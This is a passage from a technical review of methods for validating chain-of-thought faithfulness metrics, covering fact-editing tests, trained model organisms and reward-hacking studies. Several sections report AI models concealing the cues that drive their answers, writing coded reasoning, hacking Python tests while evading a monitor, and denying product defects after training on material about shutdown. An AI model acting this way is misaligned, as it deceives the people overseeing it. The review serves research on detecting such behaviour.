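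The test used 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and classifier. On BERT, the best metric averaged 76.7%. It removes the highest-scoring words and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. The worst metric only checks whether removing the highest-scoring word changes the prediction. It averaged 8.1%, because the prediction rarely changed and a tie counted as a failure.

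The comparison is partly circular because one of the methods that supplied the "faithful" explanations scores each word by how much removing it lowers the probability, which is almost what the winning metric measures. Random scores are also easy to beat. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) still used diagnosticity to evaluate later metrics of this kind, since nobody has the true explanations to compare them with.

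### One answer for two reasons

Random words would make a poor unfaithful chain of thought because they explain nothing. Zaman and Srivastava therefore change the facts that the model works from, and call the result causal diagnosticity. Their main example uses the question "Is Rihanna a singer?" They give one copy of a model the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy the false fact that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer no. "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" is faithful to the first copy but not the second, while "Rihanna is a lawyer, not singer" is faithful to the second but not the first.

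The experimenter then runs the metric on both texts with the first copy. Over N pairs,

D(F) = (1/N) × Σ d

where d is 1 if the researcher text scores higher, 0.5 if the two scores are equal, and 0 if the lawyer text scores higher. With the half point, a metric that gave random scores, or the same score to everything, would get 0.5.

Take the filler tokens metric, which subtracts the probability of the answer after a row of dots from its probability after the text. Suppose the first copy gives "no" these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

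| Text before the answer | P(no) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher | 0.99 | 0.99 − 0.95 = 0.04 |
| Lawyer | 0.70 | 0.70 − 0.95 = −0.25 |
| Dots | 0.95 | |

The researcher text scores higher, so the pair earns 1 point. In the binary version of the metric, the answer is "no" in every row, so both texts count as unfaithful and the pair earns 0.5.

The two texts in each pair have nearly the same length and style, and "researcher" and "lawyer" are interchangeable, so neither word count nor occupation reveals the label.

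There are four tasks:

- Fact-checking uses yes-or-no questions like the one about Rihanna.
- The analogy task asks the model to complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" with a country. One copy has Paris as the capital of France and the other has Lyon. Both can answer "France", but only the first can do so because Paris is a capital.
- Object counting asks, for example, how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is 2, and it is still 2 for a copy that takes countertops for fruit and grapes for furniture.
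- Multi-hop reasoning asks questions such as whether Baldwin has more children than Eastwood. One copy has Baldwin with 3 children and the other with 4, but Eastwood has 7 in both.

Zaman and Srivastava ran the tasks on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and edited the facts with MEMIT, which changes selected weights, and with in-context editing. In-context editing only puts the new fact in the prompt and tells the model to use it, so the two "copies" are one model with two prompts. They used it for the main results, partly because it works better when changing one fact should also change others. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) had found that a simple version of in-context editing outperformed other editing methods on such edits.

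### The scores

These are the main results, with Qwen first and Gemma second. Simulatability applies to explanations written after the answer, and the other columns to reasoning written before it.

| Task | Filler tokens | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Paraphrasing | CC-SHAP | Simulatability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact-checking | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.501 / 0.507 |
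| Analogy | 0.561 / 0.810 | 0.534 / 0.859 | 0.590 / 0.639 | 0.535 / 0.430 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.501 / 0.501 |
| Object counting | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.499 / 0.500 |
| Multi-hop | 0.682 / 0.585 | 0.468 / 0.435 | 0.542 / 0.402 | 0.448 / 0.525 | 0.442 / 0.488 | 0.502 / 0.512 |

The filler tokens metric ranked first overall and scored significantly above 0.5 in all eight cases. Simulatability stayed near 0.5 because almost every pair tied. For example, an observer can predict "no" equally well from either text about Rihanna.

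Continuous scores did better than binary ones in most cases. On fact-checking with Qwen, switching from binary to continuous scores raised the result for filler tokens from 0.500 to 0.828 and for early answering from 0.496 to 0.756. Paraphrasing was an exception on object counting, where its result fell from 0.531 to 0.425.

Filler tokens' lead depends on the model. When Zaman and Srivastava switched to the instruction-tuned version of Qwen at the same size, filler tokens scored only 0.578 on fact-checking, and with 72 billion parameters they scored 0.538. On object counting, their score rose from 0.663 with the smaller of these two models to 0.903 with the larger.

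### Why an earlier version reached a different conclusion

An earlier preprint of the paper drew the more pessimistic conclusion that no metric beat 0.5 across all the models and tasks. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, beating 0.5 in five of eight cases. Two scoring rules differ between the versions. In the preprint, a tie scored zero, as in the work of Chan and colleagues. The preprint also used the absolute change in probability, whereas the published paper keeps its sign.

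Dropping the sign can reverse a result. In the Rihanna example, the absolute scores are 0.04 for the researcher text and 0.25 for the lawyer text, so the pair earns 0 points instead of 1. The absolute version may still be a reasonable measure of how much the model depends on the text, because the lawyer text did move the answer further. The signed version measures how far the text supports the answer.

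Some of the scores for Gemma show how much changed:

| Metric and task | Preprint | Published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulatability, fact-checking | 0.077 | 0.507 |
| Filler tokens, fact-checking | 0.280 | 0.893 |
| Filler tokens, object counting | 0.266 | 0.843 |
| Paraphrasing, object counting | 0.581 | 0.385 |
| CC-SHAP, fact-checking | 0.598 | 0.598 |

Giving half a point for ties can explain the change in simulatability's score if about 86% of the pairs were ties. It can't fully explain the change for filler tokens, because even if every pair they failed to win in the preprint had been a tie, their fact-checking score would have risen only to 0.280 + 0.720 ÷ 2 = 0.64. It also can't explain why paraphrasing's score fell, since a more generous rule for ties can't lower a score. The sign is the most likely cause of the other changes, and a footnote in the published paper confirms that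 it significantly affects the results. CC-SHAP doesn't use such a difference in probability, and its scores are identical in both versions on three of the tasks. Its scores differ on multi-hop reasoning, so something else must have changed there. The published paper doesn't report the effect of each change separately, so it is unclear how much of the reversal each one caused.

The ranking of metrics therefore depends partly on a scoring choice that has little to do with the explanations. The tie rule also inflated the benefit of continuous scoring in the preprint, where the score for filler tokens on fact-checking with Qwen rose from 0.008 to 0.824.

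### A fluency score would do better

The test assumes that each edit worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text and is lower for more predictable text. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4. An edited copy that has learned the false fact should have lower perplexity on the faithful explanation than on the unfaithful one. On fact-checking, this was true of nearly every pair for both models.

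That result also provides a baseline, a faithfulness metric that only measures how predictable a text is. Its diagnosticity would be the share of pairs in which the faithful text has the lower perplexity, which is what the check measures. On fact-checking, it would score close to 1.0 and beat every metric in the main table. Even the improved version of filler tokens, which uses a single group of dots, reached only 0.948 on Qwen and 0.928 on Gemma.

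A metric can score well on this task without measuring faithfulness. In the example about Satchel Paige and hurling, the faithful explanation repeats the planted fact almost word for word, so a program that counted the words each explanation shares with the prompt could pick the right one without running the model. A high score therefore shows that a metric can tell a text that agrees with the prompt from one that contradicts it, which a valid faithfulness metric should be able to do, but many invalid ones would too.

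The formula for the filler-tokens metric suggests that it may measure little more than which explanation leaves the model more confident. The dots are meant to show what the model would do without its reasoning, but they contribute almost nothing to this test. When a single group of dots replaces the whole text, the corrupted prompt is identical for both explanations. If the model's preferred answer is also the same, the probability after the dots cancels out, and the comparison depends only on which text leaves the model more confident. The type of filler then can't matter. On fact-checking, Qwen's score was 0.948 whether the filler was dots, stars, dashes, dollar signs or paragraph marks.

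Choosing different tasks wouldn't remove the problem, because the fluency score does better as a metric when the edits do better on the perplexity check. The experimenter needs a way to check the edits without using the explanations, and the fact-checking task provides one. A model with the correct fact, that Rihanna is a singer, answers yes, so if it answers no after the edit, the edit probably caused the change. On the other three tasks, the correct answer is the same with and without the edit, so the answer can't show whether the edited model used the false fact. After confirming the edits separately, the experimenter could reword the explanations in each pair until they were equally predictable and see which metrics still did better than chance.

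### When the edit fails

On the analogy task, the faithful text had the lower perplexity in fewer than half of the pairs. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that well-known facts about capital cities conflicted with the edits, and they call the results for this task unreliable.

This makes CC-SHAP's score of 0.939 on Gemma hard to interpret. If an edit fails, the model still treats Paris as the capital of France, and neither explanation is clearly less faithful than the other. A faithfulness metric should score about 0.5 on such pairs. If more than half of the edits failed, even a perfect metric should score below 0.75 overall. Either the perplexity check underestimates how many edits worked, or CC-SHAP was responding to something other than faithfulness.

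The wording of the explanations may be one reason some scores are far from 0.5. The explanation about cities is true for both copies, so the test can use only the copy with the changed capital. The faithful explanation therefore always has the form "Paris is a city in France", and the unfaithful one always mentions capitals. A metric that tended to rate one of these forms higher would score far above or below 0.5 regardless of the facts encoded in the model. This would fit the gap between CC-SHAP's 0.939 on Gemma and 0.318 on Qwen, and the fall in the filler-token score from 0.934 to 0.358 and then 0.218 on larger versions of Qwen.

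Editing Qwen's weights with MEMIT improved the perplexity check's results on analogies and object counting but cut its fact-checking result by about half. The filler tokens metric scored 0.498 on fact-checking, 0.768 on analogies and 0.496 on object counting. It failed on object counting even though the perplexity check had improved there, which suggests that predictability isn't the whole explanation. Filler tokens may instead work only when the false fact is visible in the prompt, so that an unfaithful text openly contradicts it.

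Other research gives reasons to distrust both ways of planting a fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F. Prompted models used the facts in related tasks, but often abandoned them when told to reason from first principles or when another model argued against them. AlphaEdit, which edits weights directly, did poorly throughout. Training the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that assumed the fact worked much better, except for facts that contradicted basic knowledge. A prompt may be enough for a one-sentence explanation, but a model that reasons at length has more chances to reject the planted fact. Synthetic documents would be a more reliable way to plant a cause, but would take much more work per fact.

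Perplexity may also be a weak sign that an edit worked. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three weight-editing methods (not including MEMIT) on Llama 3 8B. In one example, the edited model gave the new answer, "DC Universe", to an open question, but chose its old answer, "New Gods", when given both as options. One method made the new answers thousands of times more probable than the old ones, but the model still often failed to choose them. The perplexity check only detects such shifts in probability, which can occur while the model keeps its original belief.

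### Explanations the model didn't write

Most of the explanations in the test are one or two sentences long and come from templates or GPT-4o. Zaman and Srivastava used these sources because a model's own explanation may not mention the edited fact, in which case nobody would know which text was faithful. But this means the experimenter put even the "faithful" text into the model's context. That text matches the planted fact but may not record any reasoning the model carried out.

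They also had Qwen write its own explanations, of up to 100 tokens. The filler-token metric's scores dropped to between 0.485 and 0.528 on the four tasks, and paraphrasing came first overall, with 0.596 on fact-checking and 0.670 on multi-hop reasoning. They report that the averages across tasks didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, though the top-scoring metric changed. On analogies and object counting, the model's explanations often didn't reflect the edits, so many of the labels may be meaningless, and the results don't establish that paraphrasing is the better metric.

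The pairs also cover only one kind of unfaithfulness, in which the text gives the wrong fact as its reason. They don't include derivations written to justify an answer that was already settled, or derivations that leave out a professor's hint. A corruption metric could score well on these pairs and still fail to detect either of those.

Finally, the design only works for metrics that can score a text supplied from outside, one question at a time. Some tests change the question, have the model explain itself again, and check whether the new explanation mentions the change. The prepared pairs can't be used in these tests, because the model writes a new explanation. Hint verbalization, one of the most widely used measures of faithfulness, works this way, so the design can't be applied to it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still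 lists as an open question whether current metrics measure faithfulness, consistency between outputs, or something narrower.

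## Models trained with known hidden dependencies

Researchers can also plant a cause by training a model to depend on it, then have the model write its own explanations. Such a model is called a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. The dependence is stored in the model's weights, unlike a hint, which is visible in the prompt. The experimenter can also choose how strong the dependence is and whether the model's explanations mention it.

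In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained model organisms specifically to test faithfulness metrics. The metrics mostly behaved as predicted, but the way the researchers built and prompted the organisms guaranteed much of that agreement.

### Three organisms and three scores

Liu and colleagues used OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open-weight reasoning model, and three kinds of puzzle. The first asks for the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate, the second asks for dates or numbers of business days, and the third asks for the size of the largest connected group of 1s in a grid. They chose these puzzles because a different model, Qwen3-4B, solved 15% to 18% of them without a chain of thought and at least 92.5% with one.

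For each kind of puzzle they fine-tuned copies of OLMo on 5,000 examples. One copy learned from ordinary correct reasoning and served as a healthy control. The others each learned what the researchers call a pathology:

- Post-hoc reasoning: the prompt gives the correct answer and asks for plausible reasoning to support it. The training chains are the same correct ones that the control saw.
- Encoded reasoning: the chain goes through the normal steps, but a fixed codebook replaces the numbers and key words. In the grid puzzles, 1 becomes "minnow", 5 becomes "shark" and the grid becomes a "sea-chart".
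- Internalized reasoning: the chain is about a different puzzle. A question about a binary string might get a page of date calculations, followed by the right answer to the original question.

The three metrics compare p, the probability of the model's answer after its own chain, with p′, the probability of the same answer after an intervention:

- necessity = (log p − log p′) ÷ −(log p + log p′), where p′ is the probability with no chain
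- substantivity = the same formula, where p′ is the probability after an equally long chain about an unrelated puzzle
- paraphrasability = (log p′ − log p) ÷ −(log p + log p′), where p′ is the probability after another model has reworded the chain

All three scores range from −1 to 1, and higher scores are healthier. A paraphrasability of 0 means rewording made no difference, and a negative score means rewording made the answer less likely.

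Dividing by the sum of the logarithms can make necessity high for a confident model even when it would nearly always give the same answer without the chain. If removing the chain lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.10, necessity is 0.64, but if it lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.90, necessity is 0.83. The simple difference that Zaman and Srivastava use would be 0.50 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. Small changes in confidence during training can also change the score a lot. If p rises from 0.95 to 0.99 while p′ stays at 0.90, necessity rises from 0.35 to 0.83.

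Liu and colleagues predicted this pattern:

| Model | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy | Positive | Near 0 | Positive |
| Encoded | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Internalized | Positive | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Post-hoc | Near 0 | No prediction | No prediction |

They measured the scores before fine-tuning and at four points during it. They report the change from the starting model as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Each organism's main score fell, as predicted. That score was necessity for the post-hoc organism, paraphrasability for the encoded one, and substantivity for the internalized one.

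Other signals were less consistent. The encoded organism's paraphrasability signal was strongest early in training and faded later, most visibly on the grid puzzles. Its substantivity should have stayed at its starting value, but at the last checkpoint it was still too low on the calendar puzzles and slightly too high on the grid puzzles. Liu and colleagues suggest that some signals need longer training to appear, and recommend measuring throughout training. Alternatively, the organism itself may have changed. If it gradually stopped needing its coded text, the fading paraphrasability signal would be correct. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have needed a separate measure of how much the organism relied on the code at each checkpoint.

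### The answer in the prompt

The post-hoc organism's low necessity score came largely from the prompt used to measure it. Liu and colleagues told the model to write no reasoning but left the sentence giving the correct answer in the prompt. Any model that can copy a number would then give the same answer with or without a chain of thought. The original OLMo, without fine-tuning, would probably also score low with that prompt.

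The test is therefore circular. The researchers called the chains post-hoc because the answer was available without them, which is also what necessity measures. A metric that failed this test would be useless, so passing it is some evidence for the metric. But the test does not cover the worrying kind of post-hoc reasoning, in which the model has settled on an answer by itself and nothing in the prompt reveals it.

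Cohen's d grew during training. If the prompt also contained the answer in the starting measurement, fine-tuning had some effect, though it may only have made the model better at copying. A more informative test would remove the answer from the prompt and measure necessity again. These puzzles are hard to solve without writing, so the organism would probably need its chain again and necessity would rise. That would mean the prompt caused the post-hoc reasoning and training put no hidden dependency in the weights.

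The organism also may not have taken its answers from the prompt. It learned to write correct solutions, so it may have taken each answer from its own chain of thought, which would reach the same answer the prompt gave. Putting a wrong answer in the prompt would distinguish these cases. If the prompt gives 9 and the chain of thought leads to 7, a final answer of 9 would show that the model used the prompt, and 7 would show that it used the chain.

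The location of the answer matters for other metrics too. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, study the conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X), or how much the chain Z reduces uncertainty about the output O for someone who already knows the prompt X. This is close to zero for the post-hoc organism, because the prompt already reveals the answer. But Anwar and colleagues point out that it can be above zero even when the chain is a post-hoc explanation. For example, a model might state an answer in its first few words and justify it for the next page, and that page would predict the answer very well. A metric based on this quantity could therefore correctly give the organism a low score but give a more realistic case of post-hoc reasoning a high one.

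### Coded text

The encoded organism is a better test because rewording a chain is a different operation from writing it in code. But the prompt contained the codebook and a worked example, so anyone who could read the prompt could decode the chain.

The effect was also small. In a check with different paraphrasing settings, the encoded organism's average paraphrasability ranged from −0.020 to −0.048, with standard deviations of 0.043 to 0.059. A score of −0.048 would result if rewording lowered the probability of the answer from 0.80 to about 0.78. If healthy chains averaged 0 with the same spread, and both sets of scores were normally distributed, the AUROC for telling a single encoded chain from a healthy one would be about 0.72.

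One reason may be that the paraphrases often kept the code words. Liu and colleagues asked the paraphrasing model to change the wording but keep the meaning, so a word like "minnow" in a text about a sea-chart may well have remained. Replacing each code word with a near synonym, such as "small fish", would be a more direct test. Liu and colleagues found similar scores with two different paraphrasing models. This is evidence of reliability in Tomsett and colleagues' terms, but both models may have kept the same code words.

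A coded chain may also be faithful. If someone translated "minnow" back into 1, the text might accurately record how the model solved the puzzle, but an ordinary reader can't follow it in code. A metric that detects this organism is therefore detecting illegible text, which matters for monitoring but doesn't show that the metric would detect a false account in plain English.

### Did the reasoning move inside the model?

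The internalized organism has the same circularity as the post-hoc one. Its chain is already about an unrelated puzzle, so when Substantivity replaces that chain with text about another unrelated puzzle, the change should make little difference, whatever the model is doing internally.

A model that was guessing could produce the whole predicted pattern, because the scores use the probability of whatever answer the model gave, right or wrong. Suppose it gives its guess a probability of 0.3 after either of the irrelevant texts and 0.1 with no text. Its substantivity is then 0 and its necessity is 0.31, which fits what Liu and colleagues predicted for internalized reasoning. But the probability might drop without text only because the model was fine-tuned to write something before answering. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions can inflate scores in this way for models trained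 heavily on one format.

The claim that the reasoning moved inside the model therefore depends on the model staying accurate. Liu and colleagues report that it was hard to keep accuracy high while training the encoded and internalized organisms, and they think this may explain some of the unexpected scores. The problem is more serious for the internalized organism, because a model that stops writing out its reasoning and also stops getting the answers right may have lost the reasoning altogether.

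Falling accuracy doesn't rule out some internal reasoning, but the model would have to do better than it did without a chain before fine-tuning. Suppose OLMo originally solved 15% of the puzzles with no text. After fine-tuning, there are three cases to distinguish (the numbers are invented):

| Accuracy with irrelevant text | Accuracy with no text | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 15% | The model computes internally while writing the irrelevant text |
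| 60% | 60% | The model learned to solve the puzzles without writing anything |
| 15% | 15% | The model is guessing |

Substantivity could be near 0 in every row, but only the top row matches Liu and colleagues' definition, in which the model uses the processing steps that come with writing the chain but doesn't put its reasoning into words.

They also use OLMo before fine-tuning as the healthy reference point, though they acknowledge that it might already have had some of these problems. *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, a blog post that follows OLMo-3 through four public checkpoints of its original training, found that the later training stages changed how faithful its chains of thought were, in some cases for the worse. Cohen's d measures how far an organism moved from its starting point, but not whether that starting point was faithful.

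### Known preferences

Other researchers have trained causes into models and checked them much more carefully, though usually for purposes other than testing faithfulness metrics. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini numerical preferences. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and assigned each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. The chosen option was the one with the higher total:

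score of an option = Σ (weight of attribute × value of attribute)

The models saw 50 choices by each decision-maker but never the weights. As a manipulation check, Plunkett and colleagues had the fine-tuned models make 50 new choices for each decision-maker and estimated the weights behind those choices with logistic regression. The estimates correlated closely with the intended weights (r = 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model). The researchers could therefore measure the weights the models had learned, which could differ from the intended ones.

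They then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 and 0.50. The original models' reports had almost no correlation with those weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about condos doesn't explain the result. Training the models to report the weights for half of the decision-makers raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. This training also improved their reports about preferences that nobody had trained into them.

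These reports aren't chains of thought. The models made their choices by answering "A" or "B" with no reasoning, and Plunkett and colleagues leave the application to chains of thought for future work. But random weights would be very useful there, because they can make a sensible-sounding reason false. Suppose a model's learned weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for size, and it compares two condos on a scale from 0 to 1:

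| Condo | Ceiling height | Size | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 72 − 32 = 40 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 40 − 4 = 36 |

The model picks A. If its chain of thought recommends A for its high ceilings and spaciousness, half of the explanation is false, because condo A's size counted against it. A judge who reads only the text would have no reason to object. The learned weights also provide ground truth about how much each attribute matters, so a researcher could check whether a metric gives lower scores to chains that misstate the more important attributes.

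### Rewarded shortcuts

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) report the closest existing experiment to a proper test of concealment. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions. In 90% of the training questions, a cue such as a professor's opinion pointed to a wrong answer, and the model was rewarded for giving that answer. The other questions had no cue, and the model was rewarded for answering correctly.

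Before this stage, they prepared the model in different ways. One copy learned from chains of thought that another model had edited to acknowledge the cue. A second learned to ignore cues, and a third had no special preparation. These are the results after reinforcement learning, for cues that weren't part of the preparation:

| Preparation | Follows the cue | Acknowledges it when influenced | Influenced without acknowledging it |
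| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledge cues | Over 99% | 94% | 6% |
| None | Over 99% | 11% | 88% |
| Ignore cues | Over 99% | 1% | 99% |

The last column is (1 − acknowledgement rate) × influence rate, averaged over the cues. All the models depend on the cues almost completely, but one nearly always acknowledges this and another almost never does.

Turpin and colleagues also used a good manipulation check. A model might have given the cued answer anyway, so instead of just removing the cue, they pointed it at two different options in turn and counted the model as influenced only if its answer followed the cue both times.

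They measured faithfulness only with a judge that knew which cue to look for. This shows which model discloses the cue, but it doesn't test a metric. Researchers could now apply other metrics to these models. Early answering would probably give all three copies similar, low scores, because the cues are easy enough to follow without written reasoning. If so, it would fail to distinguish the model that acknowledges the cue from the two that usually don't.

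The disclosing model would need more controls before it could serve as the faithful example. By the end of training, it acknowledged a cue almost every time, whether or not the cue had influenced it. Its balanced accuracy, the average of how often it acknowledged cues that had influenced it and how often it correctly left out an acknowledgment, peaked at 77% and then fell to 57%, where guessing would score 50%. It had also started writing phrases such as "I notice my data indicates" on questions with no cue. A metric that responded to such phrases would separate the models well without measuring faithfulness.

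In *Believe it or Not: Mechanistic Interpretability of Learned Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Singhal and Kumar trained only a model that conceals its use of a hint. Their version of Gemma 3 1B never mentions the hint, but it answers 98% of questions correctly with the hint and 38% without, which confirms that the hint matters. They used the model to test detectors that look for unusual internal activity. Without a matching model that discloses the hint, a detector could succeed by picking up the fine-tuning or the use of a hint rather than the concealment.

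### Three models with degraded reasoning

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) damaged models' chains of thought in three ways to test a method for repairing them. The three ways differ in how much the experimenter knows about the cause.

They trained one model, GPT-OSS-120B, to write shorter reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the average length fell from 71 sentences to 24. A judge's rating of how complete and readable the reasoning was fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The experimenters know that they rewarded brevity, but not which causes of the answer, if any, the shorter text leaves out. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* is a reason not to label shortened chains as unfaithful without further evidence.

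This is also the only one of the three models for which Anwar and colleagues report something like a corruption metric. They sampled continuations from successively longer parts of each chain and counted the chains in which at least one passage changed the probability of the final answer by more than 0.10. The share was 41.9% before compression (95% interval 34.8% to 49.0%) and 37.4% after (30.8% to 43.9%). The intervals overlap heavily, so there may have been no real change. Even a clear change would be hard to interpret, because cutting repetition could make each remaining sentence matter more.

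The second model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, was trained to write Python programs while a monitor read its reasoning. It was rewarded for passing two visible tests and for not being flagged by the monitor. A third, hidden test checked whether each program worked. At the chosen checkpoint, 86.3% of the programs passed the visible tests but failed the hidden one, and were labelled hacks. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the hacks and 2.9% of the other programs, so its flags didn't help identify hacks. The hidden test has the advantage of providing a label that doesn't depend on the chain of thought. But a program with an unintentional bug can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden one, so some chains of thought may have been wrongly labelled as concealing a hack.

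The third model was a customer-service assistant that denied product defects. Researchers fine-tuned it first on documents that taught it to hide defects, then on documents that described the threat of shutdown and a monitor that would read its reasoning. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning. When the prompt mentioned a defect, the model denied it 55.6% of the time, and a monitor that read its reasoning detected 39.5% of these denials. The denials are easy to verify because the defect is in the prompt, but their cause is less certain because the documents could have changed the model's behaviour in several ways.

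The repair method trains the model to make its chain more informative about its output, using the mutual information from Anwar and colleagues' earlier paper. It helped in both of the latter cases, so one might think of using the damaged and repaired versions as a concealing model and a disclosing one. But the behaviour changed as well:

| Model | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after | Detected before | Detected after |
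| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python programs | 86.3% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Product defects | 55.6% | 24.5% | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Anwar and colleagues found both revelation, where a model keeps its behaviour and becomes more open about it, and replacement, where it switches to different behaviour. Only revelation would give a matched pair, because after replacement a metric might be responding to the better behaviour rather than to greater openness.

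Of these studies, only the one by Liu and colleagues set out to test faithfulness metrics on its model organisms. The code-repair models of Jia and colleagues are a partial exception, though training them may have directly changed the metric's score.

### One dependence, disclosed or concealed

A stronger test would train the same dependence into two copies of a model and have only one of them disclose it. For example, an experimenter could train both copies of an assistant that chooses between two apartments to prefer the one on the higher floor. One copy would learn from chains of thought that give the floor as a reason, and the other from chains that give different reasons, such as the kitchen or the street. The chains should otherwise have the same length and style, so that a metric can't distinguish the copies by how they write.

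The manipulation check swaps the two floor numbers, leaves everything else unchanged, and records how often the choice switches. It doesn't use what the model wrote, so it doesn't favour any metric that scores the text. If the two copies switch equally often, they depend on the floor equally.

The design also needs two controls. The original model shows what the metrics do when the dependence is absent. The second control is a copy that mentions the floor but isn't influenced by it. The habit that Turpin and colleagues' disclosing model developed shows why this copy is needed. Without it, a metric that rewards any mention of the floor would look valid.

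Finally, the experimenter should train models with several strengths of the dependence, for example by making the higher apartment the right choice in 70%, 85% or 100% of the training examples. Jia and colleagues did something similar at a single strength, using arithmetic problems in which a professor's guess was right 75% of the time. If a metric detects only fine-tuning, its score would change between the original model and the model with the weakest dependence, then stay level as the dependence gets stronger.

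Suppose an experimenter tests two metrics on these models. Text dependence is the fall in the probability of the choice when the chain is removed. For prediction, an observer reads the chain and predicts whether swapping the floors will switch the choice, and the score is the share of correct predictions. The numbers are invented:

| Model | Choice switches with the floor | Text dependence | Prediction |
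| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 5% | 0.50 | 95% |
| Weak, disclosed | 45% | 0.34 | 90% |
| Weak, concealed | 45% | 0.33 | 55% |
| Strong, disclosed | 90% | 0.08 | 92% |
| Strong, concealed | 90% | 0.07 | 10% |
| Mentions the floor but ignores it | 5% | 0.49 | 5% |

Text dependence falls as the floor becomes more important, because the model can read the floor numbers in the prompt and no longer needs its chain of thought. The metric therefore detects the model's dependence on the floor well. But it doesn't detect concealment, because the open and secretive copies get almost the same score.

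The prediction score, by contrast, stays high for the copies that disclose the floor and falls for those that conceal it, with a larger drop when the dependence is stronger. It is also low for the model that falsely claims to use the floor, because the observer relies on that claim and predicts a switch that doesn't happen.

Both metrics would have looked excellent if the experimenter had compared only the strong, concealing copy with the original model, because text dependence falls from 0.50 to 0.07 and prediction from 95% to 10%. Liu and colleagues made this kind of comparison, between each organism and the model it came from. The disclosing copy reveals the difference between the two metrics.

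The prediction metric has an unfair advantage here because a question about swapping the floors draws the observer's attention to the floors. A fairer version would mix that question with many others, such as questions about swapping the rents, the kitchens or the street names.

Keeping the dependence the same in both copies may be the hardest part. A copy that learns to write "this one is on a higher floor, so I prefer it" may come to rely on that sentence, while the concealing copy goes straight from the prompt to the choice. The two would then depend on the floor equally but in different ways, and text dependence might correctly give them different scores. To check for this, the experimenter can have both copies choose without writing anything and swap the floors again. If the disclosing copy switches much less often than the other, part of its preference depended on the text.

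One pair of models would still be weak evidence. With six independent pairs, each built around a different hidden preference, a metric would have a 1 in 64 chance of ranking the two models correctly in every pair by luck.

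## Whether results on planted cases carry over to ordinary reasoning

A metric could rank every pair of model organisms correctly and still fail on an ordinary model. Anyone who validates a metric on planted cases and then uses it elsewhere relies on this argument:

1. The metric separates faithful from unfaithful chains in planted cases.
2. Naturally unfaithful chains resemble the planted ones in whatever the metric responds to.
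3. So the metric also separates faithful from unfaithful chains in ordinary models.

Hints, edited facts and model organisms can only support the claim that a metric works on planted cases. The further claim that planted cases resemble ordinary reasoning could easily be false. For example, a metric might do well on planted cases because models write shorter chains when given the answer. It would then miss a model that rationalizes at length. Tomsett and colleagues had a similar problem when their results on rule-generated images were a poor guide to more complex image classifiers.

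Testing the resemblance requires natural chains whose labels don't come from planting.

### Natural chains with human labels

*FaithCoT-Bench*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, provides human labels. Of its 378 questions, 100 each are on logic, common misconceptions and algebra, and the other 78 are very hard biomedical questions. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the chains of thought.

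Two experts labelled each chain separately, discussed the cases they disagreed on or felt unsure about, and then checked each other's labels. They discarded any case they couldn't settle. Their instructions told them to judge the reasoning, not whether the answer was right. They looked for eight signs of unfaithfulness, in two groups:

- Post-hoc reasoning: arguing mainly for the chosen answer, barely analysing the other options, revising earlier conclusions to fit the answer, or sounding confident without giving support.
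- Spurious reasoning: skipping essential steps, reversing a conclusion without explanation, giving weak or irrelevant reasons, or writing mostly incoherent steps.

Skipped steps were the most common sign, at 24% of the total.

The benchmark compares eleven detectors: random guessing, perplexity, five tests that alter the chain or the answer options, two measures based on token probabilities, and two AI judges. It reports F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged chains that the experts also called unfaithful) with recall (the share of unfaithful chains that the detector flagged):

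F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

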